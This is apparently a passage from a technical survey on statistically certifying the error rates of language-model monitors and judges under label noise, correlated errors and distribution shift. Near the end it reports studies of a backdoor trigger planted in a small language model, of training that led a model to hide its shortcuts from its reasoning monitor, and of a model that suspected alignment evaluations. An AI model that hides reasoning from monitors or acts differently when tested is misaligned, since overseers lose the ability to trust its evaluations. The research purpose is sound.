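
### Correct labels

The procedures for certifying a threshold use labels to count errors, so a bound is only as reliable as the labels. If another language model judges which answers are correct, the bound limits how often that model labels accepted answers as incorrect.

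Even a few mistakes by the judge that labels the answers can make the bound too low. Suppose a system accepts 500 of 1,000 held-out answers, and the labels mark four of the 500 as wrong. As calculated earlier, this gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the selective risk. If the judge also approved ten wrong answers, 1% of the 1,000, and the system accepted all ten, the true error count is 14, or 2.8%, and the bound should have been about 4.3%. More data labeled the same way would not help, because the judge would keep making such mistakes. They may well be concentrated among the accepted answers, since the judge can miss the same errors as the monitor.

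The opposite mistake, marking correct answers as wrong, only makes the bound more cautious. Random mistakes can therefore look harmless, because most accepted answers are correct and so most random flips mark correct answers as wrong. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of held-out labels at random, the error rate among Qwen's accepted answers fell from 7.0% to 2.8%, while coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%.

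When a model judges other models' answers, its mistakes are systematic rather than random. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had chosen it too. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

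A small set of human labels can correct for this. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use one to estimate the judge's catch rate t (the share of errors it flags) and its false alarm rate f. If the true error rate is exactly α, the judge flags the share

α′ = f + (t − f)·α.

The developer then tests the judge's verdicts on a large set against α′ instead of α. If the limit α is 5% and the judge flags 60% of errors and 1% of correct answers, α′ is 3.95%. A developer who tested the verdicts against 5% instead could certify a system with a true error rate of 6.8%.

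The test also lowers its threshold to allow for uncertainty in t and f, which can cancel the benefit of having a judge. For example, the limit might be 5% and the true error rate 3%, with a judge that flags 80% of errors and 2% of correct answers. By Feng and colleagues' criterion, the human labels alone would then give a more powerful test, even if the judge labelled unlimited answers. This is because estimating the judge's two rates adds more uncertainty than its verdicts remove.

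Feng and colleagues describe their control of false certificates as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes error terms that vanish only as the samples grow. For example, if the human-labelled set contains five errors and the judge flags all five, the estimated uncertainty about its catch rate is zero. Yet a judge that misses 45% of errors would flag all five about 5% of the time. A cruder correction avoids this problem. If the true error rate is R and the judge catches a share t of errors, it flags at least a share t·R of all answers, so R is at most the flagged share divided by t. An upper binomial bound on the flagged share and a lower one on t, each with error probability δ/2, give an exact guarantee. If these bounds are 2% and 80%, R is at most 2.5%.

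Another correction, prediction-powered inference, averages the judge's verdicts on the large set and adds the average difference between human labels and verdicts on the small set. It usually had more power in Feng and colleagues' experiments. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares a version of it with a correction based on the judge's error rates. The prediction-powered version needs human labels for answers from the model under test. Error rates measured on one model can be reused for another only if they stay the same, which Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each pair of judge and model. For a selective risk bound, those measurements should also come from accepted answers.

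*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is unsure and passes the answer to a human reviewer if it remains unsure. Its thresholds are set using human-labelled examples to limit the error rate among the verdicts it gives. If at most 1% of its verdicts on accepted answers are wrong, and it judges at most 2% of those answers incorrect, then at most 3% of them are actually incorrect.

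### A fixed system and an unused held-out set

A certificate applies to one base model, one monitor and one threshold, under the settings used to test them. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3 4B with a standard prompt, then changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, about twice the 10% limit, even though the model's weights and the questions were the same. A new threshold, set on answers to the new prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%. A prompt in more formal language had almost no effect on the error rate. It is hard to know in advance which changes are safe, so each one needs a new test.

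If only the monitor changes, the old labels for the base model's answers are still correct. But repeatedly testing new versions on the same held-out set can eventually let a bad one pass by luck, as can trying many thresholds.

The Bonferroni correction solves this if the developer lists all the versions beforehand, but each new version usually depends on how the last one did. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, ten rounds of testing can lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different versions, and dividing δ among them keeps the guarantee valid. This loosens the bound only about as much as testing 1,001 thresholds did. If the developer looks at individual errors and retrains the monitor on them, the held-out set becomes training data, and no correction of this kind is practical. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that picking the best judge on the human-labelled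 set used for the test leads to more false certificates, unless a correction such as Bonferroni's accounts for the choice.

Fresh labels for each release avoid reuse, but false certificates still accumulate. At δ = 5%, about one release in twenty could have one. A developer can keep the chance of any false certificate within δ over an unlimited series of releases by using δ/(i(i + 1)) for release i, because these shares add up to δ. The tenth release then needs at least 381 accepted answers without an error to certify a 2% limit, compared with 149 for a single certificate.

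Another approach is to keep buying true labels while the system runs. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system that picks one of several cheap verifiers to score each answer. It accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and buys the true label for the rest. It also buys labels for a random fraction of the answers it accepts or rejects, because it would otherwise never detect its confident mistakes. The system uses these labels to adjust its thresholds as the stream continues. The resulting guarantee limits the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers over the whole stream, but it does not cover future use of any one version of the system.

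### Independent errors

If a base model is wrong on 10% of inputs and a monitor misses 5% of those errors, 0.5% of inputs lead to undetected errors. Multiplying the two rates does not require the model's and monitor's failures to be independent, provided the 5% was measured on this base model's own errors. If it was measured on another model's errors or on mistakes that testers planted, or if it is the monitor's failure rate on inputs in general, the product can be far too low.

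Engineers met the same problem in safety systems with two separately built channels, where an accident requires both to fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands do not give a system that fails once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so a failure of one channel suggests that the demand is hard and that the other is more likely to fail too. If θ_A and θ_B are the two channels' chances of failure on a given demand, then

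P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when both channels find the same demands hard. Suppose a second model checks the answers in the two-group example, and its failures are independent of the base model's within each group:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model is wrong | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Checker fails | 0% | 10% | 5% |
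| Both | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The product of the overall rates is 0.5%, but the true rate is 1%, because all the base model's errors are on hard questions, where the monitor's miss rate is 10% rather than 5%. If the failures also coincided within the hard group, the joint rate could be as high as 5%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies the same covariance argument to systems of AI agents. It notes that positive dependence helps when every component has to work, because it makes the chance that at least one fails lower than independence implies.

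Littlewood and Rushby found one case in which multiplying is safe. One channel, A, is complex and sometimes fails. The other, B, is so simple that it may be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no fault that could ever cause a failure. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which combines about 100,000 lines of software with a much simpler hard-wired backup. The argument has three steps:

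1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Given the probabilities p_A that A fails and p_B that B is imperfect, A's failure on a particular demand therefore gives no information about whether B is imperfect.

The system's failure probability is then at most p_A · p_B, where p_B is the chance that B has any fault, not its miss rate. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and doubts about one channel may raise doubts about the other, for instance if the designers misunderstood what both had to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for such faults shared by both channels and use the bound C + P_A · P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible value of C. With that value, if assessors put A's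 failure rate at one in a thousand demands and the chance that B has a fault at 1%, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

This argument does not help with a trained monitor that misses 5% of errors. Such a monitor is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound equals the base model's error rate. The argument is better suited to a small program that checks formal mathematical proofs, though C would then have to cover the chance that the formal statement does not match the original question.

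Independence is a poor default assumption for language models because their errors tend to coincide. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a larger collection of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a checker with a more capable one may therefore reduce its errors while making the remaining ones more like the base model's.

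Shared wrong answers matter most for a monitor that answers the question itself and flags any disagreement, because it misses an error exactly when it gives the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured shared wrong answers for four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across the pairs. If one model in each pair monitored the other and both were wrong equally often, the monitor would miss between 47% and 63% of errors for the most similar pair and between 2% and 4% for the least similar.

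Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select the correct answer.

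The same caution applies to two monitors on one base model. If each misses 5% of the model's errors, the pair misses 0.25% only if their misses are independent, and otherwise could miss as many as 5%. Testing the pair as a single monitor avoids assuming independence but takes far more labelled errors. Certifying a miss rate of at most 0.25% at 95% confidence takes at least 1,197 held-out errors with none missed, compared with 59 for a miss rate of at most 5%.

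## How distribution shift breaks the guarantees

A held-out set is evidence only about the distribution it came from. If deployment data come from a different distribution, a system can accept far more errors than its certificate allows, and collecting more held-out data from the original distribution does not help. The increase in errors depends on how large the shift is and which answers it affects.

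### How much damage a shift can do

The total variation distance d between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

d = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 (or 100%) for distributions with no outcomes in common. Let P describe the held-out data and Q the deployment data, including the correct answers in both cases. For a fixed threshold, "the answer is wrong and the system accepts it" is a single event, so

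Q(wrong and accepted) ≤ P(wrong and accepted) + d.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies this argument to language models that reason within a fixed budget. An average guarantee of α becomes α + d, still averaged over held-out sets. If the model and verifier stay the same, the distance between their results in the two settings is at most the distance between the two collections of problems. The inequality holds at every threshold, so a high-probability guarantee on this event weakens by the same amount.

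Selective risk can rise by more than d, because it divides accepted errors by coverage. Suppose that under P the selective risk is r and the coverage is c. The worst shift turns accepted correct answers into accepted errors, which leaves coverage unchanged, so

selective risk under Q ≤ r + d/c.

The miss rate divides by the base model's error rate e instead. Here the worst shift replaces flagged errors with missed ones. If the miss rate under P is m, then

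miss rate under Q ≤ m + d/e.

At 50% coverage, a distance of 3% can therefore add 6 percentage points to the selective risk. If the base model is wrong 1% of the time, a distance of 1% can raise the miss rate to 100%. Guarantees on missed errors therefore break most easily when the base model is accurate.

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound that also holds when the held-out examples come from different distributions. For losses of at most 1, the bound is α plus the sum of the distances between each held-out example's distribution and the new example's. With 1,000 held-out examples from a single distribution and d = 0.1%, these distances add up to 100% and the bound is useless, whereas the direct argument above adds only 0.1 percentage points. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average and measures distances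 between lists of prediction errors rather than between the raw data. A shift that changes the inputs but not the pattern of errors therefore adds nothing to the bound.

In practice, nobody knows d. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls d impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions' densities. Unlabelled inputs can at best give a lower limit on d, because two distributions can match exactly on the inputs and still differ in which answers are correct.

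### Two shifts in the two-group example

Suppose the monitor in the two-group example accepts all 500 easy held-out answers, which are all correct, and flags all 100 errors. At 95% confidence for each bound, its selective risk is at most 0.6% and its miss rate is at most 3%. Without the monitor, the system has to accept every answer or none. If it accepts every answer, the 100 errors among 1,000 held-out answers give an upper bound of about 11.7% on the error rate.

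Now suppose a law changes, and 6% of the model's answers to easy questions are no longer correct. This is a concept shift, and the questions, answers, confidence scores and monitor's scores all look the same as before. The table compares it with a change in the mix of questions, where hard questions rise from 50% to 90% of the total.

| Quantity | Certified limit | Held-out data | Nine in ten questions hard | 6% of easy answers wrong |
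|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | none | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Miss rate | 3% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| False alarm rate | 47% | 44% | 88% | 46% |
| Error rate if the system accepts everything | 11.7% | 10% | 18% | 13% |

After the law changes, 30 of the 500 answers the monitor accepts are wrong. The base model now makes 130 errors in total, so the miss rate is 30/130, or 23%. The selective risk is ten times its certified limit, although the distribution has shifted by only 3% in total variation distance.

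The change in the mix of questions is a much larger shift, with a distance of 40%, but the selective risk and the miss rate stay at zero. The system becomes less useful because it answers only 100 questions in 1,000. The false alarm rate also exceeds its limit, because most correct answers are now to hard questions, and the monitor flags those answers.

The monitor's bound on selective risk still holds after the change in mix because every answer it accepts has the same chance of being wrong. Most monitors accept answers from groups with different error rates. Suppose 95% of accepted answers come from a group that is never wrong and 5% from a group that is wrong 20% of the time. The selective risk is then 1%. If the second group grows to half of the accepted answers, the risk rises to 10%, even though the chance of error on each input has not changed.

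An operator who watched only coverage would notice the change in mix, because coverage fell from 50% to 10%. The change in the law does much more harm to the accepted answers, but the operator would see no sign of it without new labels.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this problem is general. Even if a developer knows the labelled distribution perfectly and knows exactly how common each input is in the new setting, they can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there only if this information also determines how likely each label is for each input. Otherwise, at least two labelling rules fit the information. For each input, a classifier could pick the label whose probability increases most from the first rule to the second. It would be more accurate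 under the second rule, and the developer could not tell from any amount of unlabelled data which rule is true.

They illustrate this with overlapping bell curves, but a medical test works too. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and half the patients in the labelled data are ill. A model that diagnoses the illness whenever the test is positive is wrong 20% of the time. At a new clinic, 84% of the tests are positive, compared with 60% before. There are two simple explanations:

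- More patients are ill, and the test works as before. In that case 90% of the patients are ill, and the model is wrong 12% of the time.
- Each test result implies the same chance of illness as before (75% after a positive result and 12.5% after a negative one), but positive results are more common. The model is then wrong 23% of the time.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so a method that estimates the error rate from these data alone and is right in one case must be wrong in the other. Every such method therefore depends on an assumption about the kind of shift.

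Estimates can still be useful when the assumption is roughly right. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals the error rate. The share of answers below the same threshold on new data is then the estimated error rate. In their tests on image and text datasets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimate was off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 points for an estimate based on mean confidence. But in the two-group example, the thresholded estimate would stay the same after the law changes, because no confidence score changes.

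Tests on held-out data can also miss errors on kinds of input that the data doesn't contain. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) construct two models that differ only in the weight they give to one feature. That feature is always zero in the held-out data, so both models make identical predictions there and get the same result on every test of accuracy, calibration or error rate. In a simulation where the feature was nonzero, one model kept an accuracy of 82% and the other fell to 41%.

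Shakhovska and colleagues produced the same effect in a small language model by planting a rare trigger phrase in part of its training data. On clean data, a standard conformal guarantee still looked sound. When the trigger was added to messages, the model put nearly 100% of them in the attacker's chosen class, compared with 39% for a model trained without the planted trigger. They argue that certifying a model therefore requires examining how it reaches its answers. However, they examined this language model only on clean inputs, and that did not reveal the trigger either.

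### A confidence signal that levels off

Shakhovska and colleagues also followed a classifier over several months. They trained it on January 2026 messages from war-reporting Telegram channels to predict which messages readers would forward most. One of their warning signals was 1 minus the classifier's average confidence, which would equal the error rate if the confidence scores were calibrated.

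| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus average confidence | 21.2% | 23.2% | 24.7% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| True error rate | 13.4% | 24.0% | 27.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |

The signal rose by 3 points while the error rate rose by 21. From March to May the signal fell slightly, although the classifier became less accurate each month. A similar classifier for Reddit posts about the climate had the same problem between 2019 and 2023. Its signal rose from 24.1% to 26.8%, while its error rate rose from 15.3% to 34.5%.

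Shakhovska and colleagues say the signal tracks the rise in error, and report rank correlations of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. But a rank correlation measures only whether two quantities rise and fall in the same order, and each of these uses only five periods. An operator who took the signal as an estimate of the error rate would have overestimated the Telegram classifier's error in January and greatly underestimated it in May.

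Conformal guarantees failed on the same data. The thresholds, set in January, were meant to ensure that the classifier's sets of possible labels contained the correct label 90% of the time. The sets contained it for 93% of the January messages but only 82% of the May messages.

A signal that combined the classifier's confidence with changes in the inputs and changes in which features it relied on still helped to rank the Telegram messages by estimated risk of error. Answering only the half with the lowest estimated risk reduced the error rate from 29% to 19%, which was still higher than the 13.4% error rate on all the January messages.

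### A monitor trained on other shifted data

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested whether a monitor can learn what errors look like under shift. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. BERT answered 81% of questions correctly on SQuAD, but only 18% to 48% on five other question sets.

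Each test mixed equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of the other five sets. The monitor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It received the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with the base model's five highest probabilities. One version learned only from SQuAD questions that the base model had not trained on. Another also learned from a shifted set other than the one in the test. The table gives the average coverage over all 20 pairs of shifted sets.

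| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Monitor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Monitor trained on SQuAD and another shifted set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Base model's probability averaged over 30 random variants | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Monitor that also received information from the 30 variants | 60.0% | 35.0% |
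| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The base model's probabilities performed poorly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different data. Answers with a probability of 60% were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single threshold therefore accepted too many unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones. The monitor had almost no advantage over these probabilities when a test contained only one kind of question.

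Part of the monitor's success came from recognising the source of a question. Passage lengths differ a lot between the datasets, and without passage length as an input, the better monitor's coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, losing more than half of its lead over the top probability. The monitor also helped most when the shifted dataset it was trained on resembled the one in the test. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets from web pages, and training on either one helped the monitor considerably on the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA's multi-document questions.

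The fourth row shows that a better measure of the model's own confidence can match a monitor. Kamath and colleagues got this measure by running the base model 30 times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and averaging the probabilities. This took 30 times as much computation. The best result came from giving a monitor the information from those runs.

Labelled examples from the new dataset itself were also more useful for training the base model than for training a monitor. When Kamath and colleagues added such examples to the base model's training data and thresholded its own probabilities, the average error over all coverages was 16.4%, compared with 17.9% when they trained a monitor on the examples.

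These coverages compare how well the methods rank answers by their chance of being correct. They don't show that a method can guarantee 80% accuracy, because the threshold is chosen using the correct answers to the test questions, which a developer would not have. A threshold set to give 80% accuracy on SQuAD would accept every answer, because the base model is 81% accurate there. With that threshold, the model would be at most 65% accurate on an equal mix of SQuAD and any of the other sets.

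### Later comparisons

Later studies disagree about which kind of score stays more reliable under distribution shift. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models write programs and then judge each program as correct or incorrect. The monitors used a model's activations to predict whether its verdict was right. One monitor was an ordinary probe, and another used only six directions in the activations, chosen because copying them from one example to another also transferred the verdict.

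The table gives AUROC. In the first two columns, the monitors were trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems. The new benchmark is BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The last two columns are averages over Python, C++ and Java.

| Model and score | Same benchmark | New benchmark | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: own confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
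| Qwen3-Coder: probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder: six-direction probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss: own confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss: probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss: six-direction probe | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On the new benchmark, both of Qwen3-Coder's probes did worse than chance and worse than the model's own confidence. For gpt-oss, the ordinary probe had the highest score in the table on the original benchmark and the lowest on the new one, so a developer who chose a monitor by its results on familiar data would have picked the one that did worst on new data.

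When only the programming language changed, all four probes still outperformed the model's own confidence. The problems were still of the same type, so whatever the probes had learned about difficult problems probably remained useful. Confidence hardly changed between languages, but it was already a weak signal, especially for gpt-oss.

Campos and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict if the program itself was correct, rather than if the verdict was. For gpt-oss, the ordinary probe achieved 0.859 in the same language, compared with 0.696 for the model's own confidence. In a new language, the results were 0.693 and 0.691, so the probe had almost no advantage.

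A model's own confidence can fail just as suddenly. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) studied models that pick out names in financial texts. An encoder model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar text but only 0.633 and 0.615 on two kinds of new text. A small generative model's confidence started lower, at 0.801, but fell only to 0.690 and 0.721. Agreement between repeated samples from the generative model was much better calibrated than its probabilities. On both kinds of new text, however, this reversed among the answers with the highest agreement, because the model could repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

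In other studies, monitors continued to outperform the model's own confidence. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when a language model mixes up which details in its prompt belong together. The researchers trained the probe once and kept it fixed while they introduced new vocabulary, new irrelevant text or more competing details. Under each change, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models.

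Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give one reason why a second score can help with images. A classifier's top probability does not respond to some changes in its internal features, so an image can have very unusual features without lowering the classifier's confidence. Their detector combines that confidence with a measure of how far the image's features lie from those of familiar images in the predicted class. They set it up using only familiar data, and it did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on shifted data. Unlike the other monitors, it is not trained to predict errors. This may help it, because it does not rely on patterns learned from past errors, which could stop applying.

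Adding signals does not always help. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested whether a classifier's answers stayed the same when the researchers slightly altered the image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this consistency score had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.815 for plain confidence. A monitor that combined the two kinds of signal gained almost nothing on noisy images when its training data included every type of corruption except noise. The extra signals helped only when the monitor had trained on labelled examples of the same shift.

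The monitors that did well on new data were tested on data similar to their training data or on shifts that left the cause of the errors the same. Even then, a monitor can rank answers well and still lose its guarantee. The general monitor built by Xiao and colleagues needed new labels to correct its percentages on TriviaQA. Both a monitor's scores and the model's own confidence can also get worse as a shift grows. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap between ranking by confidence and a perfect ranking widened as images became more corrupted.

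### Verifiers that meet questions they cannot judge

A change in difficulty can even reverse the ranking. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model, the prover, defend an answer in small steps while another, the verifier, challenged the weakest step. The system accepted an answer if the verifier was satisfied and the prover had not changed its mind. The study did not test a certified monitor, because the verifiers were prompted but not specially trained for this task, and no threshold was set on held-out data. But it shows what can happen when questions become too hard for a verifier.

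With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the system accepted 77% of answers to the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Of these, 84.2% were correct, compared with 52.2% of the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of much harder expert questions, 15.2% of the accepted answers were correct, a lower share than among the rest. The table compares this pair with two stronger pairs on Humanity's Last Exam.

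| Prover and verifier | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Difference from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | −7.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | +4.3 points |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | +27.9 points |

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. If so, any monitor that relies on finding a specific fault could show the same reversal, because an absence of objections may mean only that the monitor lacks the knowledge to find a fault.

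They also say that users can tell from the collapse, without any correct answers, that the verifier can't handle the data. But computing the difference in the last column requires the correct answers. Coverage can be computed without them, but it is a poor guide here. The pair with the highest coverage had almost no ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, while the best pair accepted about half.

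*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a follow-up that reused these runs, added two tests in which the prover had to defend an answer known to be wrong. The verifier rejected most of these defences. This is encouraging, but a prover that argues for an assigned wrong answer may be easier to catch than one that has made its own mistake.

### Shifts that the system causes itself

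Developers can cause a shift by training the base model to avoid the monitor's flags. Suppose a monitor catches 97 of 100 errors, and further training removes 80 of those 97 but none of the three the monitor misses. The base model now makes 20 errors and the monitor misses three of them, so its miss rate has risen from 3% to 15% without any change to the monitor. Training can also make errors harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally subjected a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model then discussed its shortcuts less often, but took a larger share of them without mentioning them.

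Testing can also cause a shift if a model recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its behaviour on the held-out data comes from a different distribution than its behaviour in use, even when the questions are the same.

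## What can still be guaranteed under distribution shift

Unlabelled deployment data alone cannot guarantee an error rate. Methods that give guarantees under distribution shift therefore either assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed, or collect labels during deployment.

### Reweighting the held-out set

Under covariate shift, the held-out labels still show how often the model errs on each kind of input, but the kinds appear in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions by giving each held-out example a weight:

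w(x) = (frequency of x in deployment) / (frequency of x in the held-out data).

Their method, weighted conformal prediction, produces ranges of possible answers, but the same weights can limit a monitor's miss rate. Because the chance of error on each input stays the same, errors on x become more or less common in proportion to w(x). Let s be the monitor's score for a new answer, with higher scores for likelier errors. Compute

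p = (w(x) + weight of held-out errors scoring s or lower) / (w(x) + weight of all held-out errors),

and accept the answer only if p ≤ α. If the new answer is wrong, the chance of accepting it is at most α on average. To see why, take the new error together with the held-out ones and forget which is new. Each of them is the new one with probability proportional to its weight, and the system misses only errors at the bottom of the ranking whose combined share of the weight is at most α.

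Suppose a held-out set contains 100 errors, 80 on routine questions and 20 on unusual ones, and the monitor scores every unusual error lower than every routine one. Routine questions make up 80% of the held-out data but only 20% of the deployment data, so they get a weight of 0.25 and unusual questions get a weight of 4. The table shows the effect of different weights when the limit on the miss rate is 5%. The system accepts an unusual answer only if the number of held-out errors that score as low or lower is no more than the number in the middle column.

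| Weights for routine and unusual questions | Held-out errors scoring as low | Average miss rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 | 19% |
| 0.25 and 4 (correct) | 0 | 3.8% |
| 0.625 and 2.5 (from a wrong estimate that half of deployment questions are unusual) | 1 | 7.6% |

Ignoring the shift produces a miss rate almost four times the permitted limit, and correcting for only part of the shift still exceeds the limit. Even the correct weights reduce the effective sample size, because a few heavily weighted examples determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 31 here instead of 100.

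In practice, the exact weights are unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from held-out ones. If the classifier gives x a probability c of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c). Any constant factor in the weights cancels out of p.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" reports a test on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On data resampled to create a shift, ordinary ranges contained it only 82.2% of the time. Weighting the data to correct for the shift raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. However, the inputs had only five features, and the shift had exactly the form assumed by logistic regression, one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights. Estimating weights for long texts or images is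 likely to be much harder.

An input that could never have appeared in the held-out data has an infinite weight, so p is 1 and the system flags the answer. Estimated weights may not provide this protection. One classifier gave about 2% of inputs a 100% probability of coming from deployment, and Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 99% to avoid infinite weights. This cap limits each weight to 99. If the weights of the held-out errors add up to 10,000, an unfamiliar input adds less than 0.01 to p, so the system might accept the answer without evidence from any similar input.

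To get a high-probability guarantee, a developer can keep each held-out example with probability w(x)/B, where B is the largest weight. The remaining examples are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the usual binomial bounds on selective risk and miss rate apply. But this can discard most of the data even when the held-out and deployment distributions are almost the same. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 for one small group and 0.99 for everyone else, so the method discards about 95% of the held-out set. The paper shows that weighted conformal prediction can also give a high-probability guarantee if run at a suitably stricter level, and identifies when each approach gives the narrower ranges.

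These methods work equally well with a monitor's scores or the base model's own confidence. They require a second model to estimate the weights, but that model is trained to predict which distribution an input comes from, rather than whether an answer is wrong.

### Withholding answers on unfamiliar inputs

Reweighting fails when deployment inputs have little in common with the held-out ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any deployment inputs, even ones chosen by an attacker who knows the model. But it assumes that every input has one correct label, given by a rule that stays the same and belongs to a known class of functions. The class must have a finite VC dimension v, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

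Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs:

1. Fit a model h from the class to the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a function c that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on accepted inputs that make up more than a share ε of the deployment sample.
3. If there is such a function, withhold answers wherever c and h disagree, and search again.
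4. If there is none, stop.

The true labelling rule is in the class and agrees with h on every labelled example. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, the search would therefore continue, because it would find the true rule or another function that disagrees with h at least as much. Each round withholds more than a fraction ε of the sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

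Withholding answers is essential because the labelled data do not determine whether h or c is right where they disagree. The unlabelled inputs are also essential because an attacker who finds one error can submit it thousands of times, and each copy looks normal on its own. A confidence threshold fixed in advance would treat every copy the same way, but Rejectron can use the unlabelled inputs to detect that many of them depend on one uncertain label.

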